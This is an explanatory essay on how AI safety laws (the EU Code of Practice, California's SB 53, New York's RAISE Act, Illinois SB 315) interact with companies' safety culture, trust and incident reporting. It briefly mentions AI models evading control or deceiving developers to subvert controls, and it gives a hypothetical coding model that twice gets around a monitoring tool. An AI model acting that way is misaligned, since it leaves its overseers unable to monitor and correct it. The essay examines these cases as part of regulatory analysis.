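# How formal AI safety regulation interacts with an organisation's existing safety culture

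## Safety culture, social capital and mandated safety frameworks

Researchers have long studied how safety laws interact with workers' existing habits in industries such as nuclear power, mining and medicine. This interaction now matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments have begun to require AI developers to write safety plans, report incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. Does the same law achieve more in a company whose engineers already trust each other and talk openly about near misses than in one whose engineers keep near misses to themselves?

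Safety regulation may help more in companies where employees already discuss problems openly, or more in companies where they don't. A duty to report incidents only works for incidents that somebody mentions, which favours the open company. But that company was probably already dealing with many of its incidents, so the law may add little there and a good deal in a company where people stay silent. The law might also strengthen or weaken trust within a company. Distinguishing these possibilities requires fairly exact terms, because engineers, psychologists and political scientists have all named concepts that are similar but distinct.

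### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in its summary of the review that followed the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. The term caught on before it had an agreed definition. In 1991, INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture*, often called INSAG-4, as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention "warranted by their significance".

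INSAG divided safety culture into two parts, a framework that managers provide and the response of staff at every level. The framework consists of a written safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough money and trained staff, and regular audits. A good response includes a questioning attitude (what can go wrong? do I need help?), care with procedures and a readiness to pass information on. INSAG held that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture, so it clearly saw law and culture as compatible. But it insisted that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It also expected every organisation that read its recommendations to protest "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

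This definition makes it hard to study how rules and culture interact, because it counts many of the rules as part of the culture. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason drew on earlier writers to distinguish culture as something an organisation *is* (its members' beliefs, attitudes and values) from culture as something it *has* (its structures, controls and policies). A safety law acts directly on what an organisation has. It is therefore clearer to use "safety culture" only for what the organisation is, meaning the shared values and habits that decide how much weight its people give to safety in their daily work. Under this definition, a company with an excellent safety manual can still have a weak safety culture.

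Reason thought an organisation needs both formal controls and a safety culture. So did Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who wrote in the foreword to a later INSAG report, IAEA (2002), that winning the commitment of the workforce matters as much as engineered safeguards and formal management systems. Reason also argued that it is hard to talk adults out of their attitudes, but that people who act in a certain way because the organisation's controls make them do so may come to think that way too. If he is right, rules can build a safety culture over time.

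Safety culture and formal safety rules were both inadequate at Chernobyl. Reason quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev on the industry's "conspiracy of silence", in which the authorities never publicised mishaps, so nobody could learn from them. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's summary of analyses of the accident, nobody had established a number of vital operating policies, so the operators did not violate them when they put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition.

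A strong shared culture can also be dangerous. Reason's example is the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s. Britain was not at war with any major power, steam had left sailors with too little to do, and officers won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Crews took massive watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed but no longer kept water out.

### Climate, psychological safety and just culture

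Safety climate is what staff say about safety in their organisation at one moment, usually measured with a questionnaire. In 1980 Dov Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire and tried it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Griffin and Curcuruto's review of the field quotes his definition of climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions", roughly the overall picture that workers share. Zohar found that workers in the same company tended to agree with each other, and that climate scores correlated with safety inspectors' ratings of the company's safety programme. Surveys are inexpensive and produce a number, so climate is a convenient stand-in for culture, but the two can differ. Answers may change after an accident or a good speech while working habits stay the same, and staff who fear their managers have a reason to give the answers the managers want.

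Psychological safety is a narrower concept. It is the belief among colleagues that they can report errors and voice doubts without being punished. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describes it as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In an earlier study, she asked hospital nurses about drug errors. One told her that the drugs were toxic and mistakes therefore serious, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse from a different team said, "You get put on trial!" Both worked in the same hospital, presumably under the same reporting procedures.

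Her 1999 study covered 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors, and this behaviour accounted for the link between psychological safety and team performance. These are associations within a single company, so they do not establish that psychological safety causes learning behaviour or better performance. Still, the nurses' answers show that one figure for a whole company's culture can hide large differences between its teams.

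Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness. Members of a close-knit group may be less willing to challenge each other because they value harmony. Psychological safety also does not guarantee that a team will consider hazards, since its members may discuss everything freely but never think to ask what could go wrong.

Reason argued that where accidents are rare, an organisation can stay wary only by collecting information on incidents and near misses. This requires a *reporting culture*, in which people own up to their slips and mistakes. He wrote that people are persuaded to report by confidentiality, quick and useful feedback, forms that are easy to fill in, and a separation between those who collect the reports and those who can punish, but that trust matters most. A regulator that receives incident reports and also imposes fines for what is in them would go against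 his advice to separate these roles, though there may be other reasons to combine them.

Trust of this kind depends on a *just culture*. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes it as a collective understanding of where the line runs between blameless and blameworthy actions. He rejected the popular idea of a "no blame" culture. Colleagues usually know who the habitual rule-benders are, and managers who let them carry on lose credibility. He illustrates the line with an aircraft technician who misses a crack in a fuselage at night:

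- The technician brings up the work stand and bright lights, as the airline's policy requires, and misses the crack anyway. He is blameless.
- The technician walks underneath with a hand-held flashlight to save effort. The error is the same, but he has knowingly made it more likely, and discipline is in order.
- The stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the aircraft is about to leave. The technician uses the flashlight because the alternative is no inspection at all. He has broken the procedure deliberately, yet Reason puts the responsibility on the company.

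Reason recommends sorting such cases with a substitution test that the airline captain Neil Johnston had proposed. The test is whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have behaved differently in the same situation. If not, punishment serves no purpose.

The third technician's case should worry lawmakers most. An authority that looks only for breaches of procedure would treat him exactly like the second, and the next technician in his position would learn to say nothing about the broken stand. In its 1991 report for the IAEA, INSAG accepts discipline for gross negligence or repeated deficiency, but warns managers against applying sanctions in ways that encourage people to conceal errors.

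### Social capital, and who trusts whom

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1993), in *Social Capital and Public Affairs*, uses "social capital" to mean features of social organisation, such as networks, norms and trust, that help people coordinate and cooperate for mutual benefit. The *Social Capital Primer* on his website describes these norms as norms of reciprocity, the inclination of people who know each other to do things for each other.

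This definition does not mention safety, and a group can use its social capital to catch errors or to cover them up. The definition also includes both the supposed causes (networks, norms, trust) and their result (cooperation). If researchers infer social capital from how well people cooperate and then use it to explain that cooperation, their reasoning is circular. They need to measure networks and trust separately from cooperation.

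Trust needs to be divided further, by who trusts whom, because a safety law passes through several relationships before it reaches the shop floor or the laboratory. Edmondson defines trust as the expectation that other people's future actions will be favourable to one's interests, so that one is willing to be vulnerable to them. Engineers may trust their immediate colleagues in this way, which helps them find one another's mistakes. Reporting those mistakes to managers depends on trust between staff and managers, because colleagues who trust each other but distrust management can easily keep an error quiet.

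INSAG wanted trust between a firm and its regulator to be limited. Its 1991 report says that regulators and operators should be open and cooperative out of a common concern for safety, but should remain formal and separate because they have different accountabilities. A firm that expects the regulator to use every disclosure against it will disclose as little as it can, but a regulator that is too comfortable with the firm will stop checking. More trust is therefore not always better in this relationship, although the case for it among colleagues is much stronger. A claim that regulation "works better where there is trust" is hard to assess without knowing which relationship it refers to.

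### How rules leave room for culture

The kind of rule matters as much as the kind of trust. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether the government intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

A prescriptive rule, also called a technology-based rule, applies to the acting stage. It specifies which equipment firms must use or which steps they must follow, such as installing a particular pollution control technology. Performance-based regulation applies to outputs. For example, the government might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer decide how to stay under the cap.

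Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and manage their own risks, instead of prescribing the precautions or the result. The article's main example is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food-safety system that the US Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry processors in 1996. A firm must identify what could contaminate the food at each stage of its process. It then picks the critical points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, decides how and how often to check, and writes down what it will do if a check fails. It must also keep records. Officials offer guides and examples, but the firm chooses the limits, procedures and technology. The firm doesn't need advance approval, although inspectors can review its plan and penalise it if the plan falls short.

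Management-based regulation leaves firms more discretion than the alternatives do. The government chooses the precaution under a prescriptive rule and the result under a performance rule, but a management-based rule lets the firm decide what its hazards are and how much control is enough. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is best justified where firms differ a great deal or change quickly, so that no single technology suits them all, and where the government cannot easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. AI development seems to meet both conditions, since its methods change within months and nobody can directly measure the probability of a rare catastrophe. A mandated safety framework is management-based regulation in this sense, because the law requires a company to write and follow its own plan for finding and managing risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI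 asks its signatories for a framework of this sort.

This discretion has a drawback, which Coglianese and Lazer analyse with a simple model of a firm's incentives. Planning costs the firm something, and only after planning does it learn whether carrying out the plan would bring a gain or a loss. If the firm expects planning to recover its cost and the plan then proves profitable, no law is needed. If the firm would not plan voluntarily but would profit from carrying out the plan, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and may include facilities that carried out only a few of their projects.

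Coglianese and Lazer believe the most common case is harder because the firm gains neither from planning nor from carrying out the plan, so the government has to enforce both. Enforcing only the carrying out can discourage planning. They imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal something useful only to the public, on which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million, the expected gain becomes a loss of $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan.

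A duty to plan does not fully solve this, because the regulator has to judge whether the firm looked properly. If the regulator cannot, Coglianese and Lazer expect plans that keep the firm's costs down at the public's expense. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant under its jurisdiction, but a 2002 federal audit found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. A firm can then settle into paper compliance, where its documents meet the rule but its work does not change.

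In this model, the firm is a single, calculating decision-maker. Real companies consist of people, some of whom will look for hazards even when the company would save money by staying ignorant. Safety culture therefore shapes how a company uses the discretion that a management-based rule leaves it. Such a rule does not necessarily work best where the culture is strong, because companies with weak cultures have the most hazards that nobody has looked for, and even a half-hearted search may find many of them.

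### A worked example with invented numbers

In economists' terms, rules and culture are *complements* if the same rule achieves more where the culture is stronger, and *substitutes* if it achieves more where the culture is weaker. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference.

Let F be 0 without the rule and 1 with it. Let C stand for the strength of a firm's safety culture, from 0 to 1. A weak firm has C = 0.2 and a strong one C = 0.8. If rules and culture are complements, the number of incidents in a year might be

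incidents = 10 − F − 4C − 4FC

and if they are substitutes it might be

incidents = 10 − 5F − 4C + 4FC.

The last term, which multiplies the rule by the culture, determines how the rule's effect changes with C. The rule prevents 1 + 4C incidents in the first equation, which increases as C rises, and 5 − 4C in the second, which decreases.

| | Firm | Without the rule | With the rule | Incidents prevented |
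|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Weak (C = 0.2) | 9.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Complements | Strong (C = 0.8) | 6.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Substitutes | Weak (C = 0.2) | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Substitutes | Strong (C = 0.8) | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The two cases differ in how the gap in incidents between the firms changes once the rule applies. The gap starts at 2.4 and doubles to 4.8 if the rule and culture are complements, but disappears if they are substitutes. Nobody could tell from records before the law which equation holds, because the firms start from the same place in both cases. Finding that firms with a strong culture have fewer incidents under the law isn't enough either. That would also be true if the equation were 10 − 3F − 4C, where the rule prevents three incidents everywhere, regardless of culture.

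The calculations so far hold C fixed, but the rule may also change it. The strong firm's engineers might take the new audits as a sign of distrust and stop volunteering problems. This would be crowding out, in which rules, monitoring or penalties weaken people's own motive to behave well. If C falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the first equation gives 6.6 incidents, compared with 6.8 before the law, so almost all of the expected benefit is lost. If C fell below 0.275, the firm would have more incidents than before the law. At the weak firm, C might rise instead, as Reason's remark about acting and believing suggests. If the rule gets people there into the habit of reporting, and C rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the firm's incidents fall to 4.2.

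With the rule in force, the second equation gives 5.0 incidents a year whatever the value of C, so the strong firm could lose most of its safety culture without any change in its predicted incidents. The loss would show only if the government repealed the rule or stopped enforcing it. At C = 0.3, the firm would then have 8.8 incidents a year, two more than before the law existed.

The equations count the incidents that happen, but real companies and regulators count only those that people report. A rule that makes staff more candid can therefore raise a company's incident count even as it improves the company.

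Under the first equation, with both changes in culture included, incidents fall from 9.2 to 4.2 at the weak firm and from 6.8 to 6.6 at the strong one. A researcher who had measured culture only before the law came in would see a large gain where culture had been weak and almost none where it had been strong, and would report that rules and culture are substitutes, even though the figures come from the equation for complements. The researcher would have confused how a rule's effect depends on the existing culture with how the rule changes that culture. A study that measures culture only once cannot answer both questions.

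## What AI safety laws ask of a company's internal conduct

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, although some rules only take effect in 2027 or 2028. All of them rely on companies to write their own safety frameworks. They differ more in their other requirements, such as who must be told about an incident, whether an outsider checks what the company reports about itself, and how the company must treat staff who object.

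### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The article doesn't specify what a good risk assessment looks like or who in the company should carry it out.

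The Code of Practice fills in this detail. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. One that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show compliance another way. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Many of the 21 probably have no model that the safety chapter covers, since the Commission considers it relevant to only a small number of providers.

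The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can request information, demand access to a model, have a model recalled, or fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

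The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to write a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards required at each tier, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next tier. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate, and whether and why the company has departed from it.

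Signatories must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that run from when they become aware of their model's involvement. They have two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make companies more willing to report, but the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines, the combination Reason advised against.

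Under the Code, a near miss on its own does not trigger any of the four deadlines, but it can oblige a company to reassess its framework or update its report on a model. A report on a serious incident should also include any data on near misses that seem connected to it.

### Commitment 8 and "healthy risk culture"

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns how the company organises itself. Its first part, Measure 8.1, requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility. It also describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be good enough:

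| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
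| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Smaller companies can use simpler versions. The arrangement makes the head of product responsible for the product's risks, but the chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, assesses them. This removes one conflict of interest, though the chief risk officer still depends on engineers to find out what is going wrong. Measure 8.2 requires the board to check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

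Measure 8.3 requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that those responsible for risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
2. The company allows people to communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and to challenge them.
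3. Staff who assess and mitigate risk have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
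7. The company does not retaliate in any way against people who publish information from their work about systemic risks, or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

Some of these examples are close to concepts psychologists already use. The second and fourth are largely about psychological safety, and a survey of the fourth kind would measure part of a company's safety climate. The sixth is an administrative task that even a company with a terrible culture could complete quickly. Because the list consists of examples joined by "and/or", a signatory could point to the easier ones and say little about the others. It is also unclear whether a regulator could reliably measure the harder ones.

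### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

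A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

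The law does not specify how good any of this has to be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans, and the enacted text keeps that approach. But a large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write vaguely. A promise to delay a launch if a specific test gives a specific result is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations".

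The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is therefore much more threatening, although in either case a developer may worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

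Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and excludes most near misses. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if someone is hurt or killed. Harm isn't required only when a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers would generally not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU's Code lists the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches.

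SB 53 partly separates reporting from punishment, since the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings any lawsuit. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, so a cautious company lawyer would probably not rely on the separation.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The duty covers use that the public cannot see, because a company may use a powerful model on its own code and research long before releasing it.

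SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection applies when they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate. It does not cover telling journalists, whereas the Code's seventh indicator appears to include publication. An engineer with a different job who discovers a problem is not a covered employee, but can still use California's general whistleblower law.

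In court, the employee first has to show that their disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order against the company must also consider the "chilling effect" on other employees who might report problems.

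Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

### New York, Illinois and auditing

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of Illinois's audit requirement.

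The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have a framework from January 2028 and to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor must assess whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and examine its internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents, though it may restrict copying and note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

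Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, but the company still selects and pays its auditor. At a panel in December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that legislators in his state were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. This is a fair objection to the Illinois law because much of what the auditor checks is whether the company kept promises it wrote for itself, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework.

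Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The reports go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency, so Illinois separates reporting from law enforcement even less than California does. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

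California's 2026 auditing legislation, SB 813 and AB 1405, began with auditors rather than developers. In the 2025 drafts, AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 allowed the state to designate private bodies that could certify developers.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

No federal statute overrode these state laws at the start of December 2026. President Trump had tried to weaken state AI laws with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

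They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the state laws require. On 19 November, however, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

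The revised bill's prospects are unclear. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might proceed without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees room for bipartisan legislation but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

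Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These resemble the oversight and assurance roles in the EU's Measure 8.1. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may matter in practice mainly because it includes Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code.

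### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can verify some of these duties without trusting the company. Others depend on what employees are willing to tell each other. Most of the important duties have a part of each kind:

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What depends on candour inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and covers the required subjects | Whether staff follow it when a launch is running late |
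| Assign responsibility for risk | Who has which job | Whether bad news reaches them |
| Report serious incidents | Whether the company reported incidents that became public | Whether staff recognised and passed on the others |
| Provide an anonymous channel | Whether the channel exists and staff know about it | Whether anyone with a concern uses it |
| Allow challenges to risk decisions | Whether there is a written procedure | Whether anyone voices a doubt before launch |
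| Learn from near misses | Whether there is a system for recording them | Whether staff mention them |

Deadlines are easiest to check when they run from a public event, such as a model's release, because outsiders can then tell whether a report was late. Incident deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so checking them requires finding out who at the company knew about the incident, and when. If an engineer notices an incident but tells no one for a month, the company's report may still look on time to the regulator.

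An outsider can check whether a developer has met SB 53's duty to publish a report when releasing a new model. The Attorney General can look at the company's website on the day of the release and see whether the report is there and contains the required summaries. A developer whose staff hide problems therefore has just as much reason to publish on time as one whose staff discuss them freely, and a competent legal team can do it even if nobody in the laboratory trusts anyone else. Culture might make a small difference, as a careless company may forget, but the omission would be obvious and easy to penalise.

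SB 53's duty to summarise assessments of risk from internal use depends on staff passing on what they notice. Suppose an engineer notices that a model the company uses to write code has twice got around a monitoring tool. It may be a harmless bug, nobody has been hurt, and investigating it would delay her team. The emergency office will learn about it only if she mentions it, her manager treats it as possible evidence of danger, and the people who write the assessment and the summary include it. If any of them leaves it out, the office can't distinguish the summary from one sent by a company where nothing happened.

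The ban on false statements may deter lying, but it doesn't ensure that the author knows what the engineer knows. It exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, and an author who never heard about the monitoring tool could honestly write that the company had found no problems.

Audits help to some extent. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. An auditor could discover that the company had ignored its own test results, or that the executive in charge of safety had no power to delay a launch. The engineer's observation would be much harder to discover if she had never written it down. She could report it through the anonymous channel, but she would need to believe that the channel was really anonymous and that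 someone would act on her report.

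## The view that rules work best where trust already exists

If the engineer in that example trusts her manager, her observation can go into the summary of internal risks that SB 53 requires. If she doesn't, the company still sends the summary on time, but without her observation. People who regard rules and culture as complements think most safety duties work this way. A rule that leaves the details to the company depends on many small acts that no inspector sees, and staff are more likely to perform them where they already trust each other.

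The best-known evidence for this view comes from regional government in Italy and does not concern safety. Two researchers later found a similar pattern in Australian mines, where the rules were much more like those AI companies now face.

### Putnam's Italian regions

In 1970 Italy created elected governments for the 15 regions that lacked them. The new governments had almost identical structures and powers, but the regions differed enormously in wealth, history and social life. Putnam and his colleagues Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti followed the governments for about two decades and reported the results in *Making Democracy Work* (1993). Because the institutions were so similar, the researchers could ask why some worked well and others badly.

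The researchers scored each government on 12 measures, including how long its cabinets lasted, how promptly it passed its budget, and how many day-care centres and family clinics it provided. For one measure, they posed as ordinary citizens with a simple question, such as how to claim back a medical bill, and recorded how quickly and fully officials answered.

A region scored higher on their index of civic life if it had more sports clubs and cultural associations per head, higher newspaper readership, and higher turnout in referendums. It scored lower if its voters often used their option to name an individual candidate on a party's list. Putnam took this as a sign of patronage because he thought Italian voters mostly did it in return for favours.

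The two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across the 20 regions, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. According to infed's *Civic community and civic engagement*, a summary of the book, Putnam concluded that civic life was by far the most significant factor explaining good government. Many of the civic regions had plenty of social and political conflict, so this kind of trust doesn't require people to agree.

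Putnam used game theory to explain why civic life would help. One of his examples is the rotating credit association. In a hypothetical one, twelve neighbours each pay $100 a month into a pot, and each month a different neighbour takes the $1,200. Whoever takes the first pot could stop paying and keep $1,100 of other people's money. A court could make him pay, but suing him might cost more than the neighbours recovered. If the same neighbours also lend him tools and sing with him in a choir, he would lose far more than $1,100 by cheating them, and they would all know about it within days.

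In infed's summary of the general version, dense networks do four things. They make cheating riskier, because a cheat could lose the benefits of all his other dealings. They strengthen norms of reciprocity, and they spread information about who is trustworthy. They also preserve the memory of past cooperation, which people can copy when a new problem comes up. People in such a community monitor one another without trying. Putnam did not think an outside authority could replace this. In a passage quoted in Wikisum's *Putnam*, a set of anonymous student notes, he calls third-party enforcement "an inadequate solution".

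The same mechanism could make a law more effective. Suppose an inspectorate oversees 100 firms and can make 20 visits a year. If 80 firms are breaking a rule and nobody reports them, the inspectors have to choose at random, and each violator has a one in five chance of a visit. If 10 firms are breaking it and their employees or competitors tip off the inspectors, every violator can be visited twice. The same law with the same budget is a much stronger deterrent in the second case, although there are also fewer violations left to prevent.

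Putnam described a vicious circle in the least civic regions, where almost everyone agreed that laws "are made to be broken", but people also demanded sterner discipline because they feared other people's lawlessness. If he was right, strict rules may be most popular in the places where they achieve the least.

These results do not show that rules and civic life are complements, because Putnam compared only regions that had the reform. The civic regions would also perform better if civic life improved public services by the same amount under any form of government, as in the equation 10 − 3F − 4C, where the rule has the same effect everywhere. To tell these possibilities apart, he would have needed to compare how much each region's services improved on those the national administration provided before 1970.

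### History, causation and measurement

Putnam traced the north's civic life to its self-governing medieval cities, and the south's lack of it to the Norman kingdom that ruled there at the time. Sidney Tarrow (1996), who had also studied southern Italian politics, thought this overlooked the state's role. Outside rulers had governed the south for centuries, and the unified Italian state then treated it differently from the north. The south's weak civic life may therefore be a result of bad government as much as a cause of it.

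Margaret Levi (1996) argued that belonging to a football club may teach people to trust their teammates, but that Putnam did not explain why it would make them trust strangers or officials. She also pointed out that governments can create trust, for instance by enforcing agreements reliably and treating people fairly. This matters for safety law because, if reliable enforcement creates trust, a legislature that waits for trust before it regulates may never regulate.

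Robert Jackman and Ross Miller (1996) questioned Putnam's adding of 12 scores together, which makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. A region with long-lasting cabinets does not necessarily have many clinics. They reanalysed the Italian data and found much less support for a cultural explanation than Putnam had. A regulator that combined survey answers, audit scores and incident counts into one figure for a company's "safety culture" would have the same problem.

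Carles Boix and Daniel Posner (1998) accepted that social capital might improve government but wanted to know how. They proposed five mechanisms:

- Citizens who follow public affairs and organise themselves can hold politicians to account.
- People obey rules more readily if they expect others to obey them, which makes enforcement cheaper.
- People start to want policies that benefit the whole community instead of favours for themselves.
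- Officials cooperate with each other and need less supervision.
- Leaders of opposing groups find it easier to compromise.

Easier enforcement and easier cooperation among officials have obvious counterparts inside a company. Accountability works differently, because engineers usually can't dismiss a bad chief executive the way voters can dismiss a bad regional government. Accountability also needs little trust between citizens and government. Italians in civic regions may have had better governments because they watched officials closely and complained effectively. If that explains most of Putnam's correlation, the lesson for AI companies is more about outside pressure than trust among colleagues.

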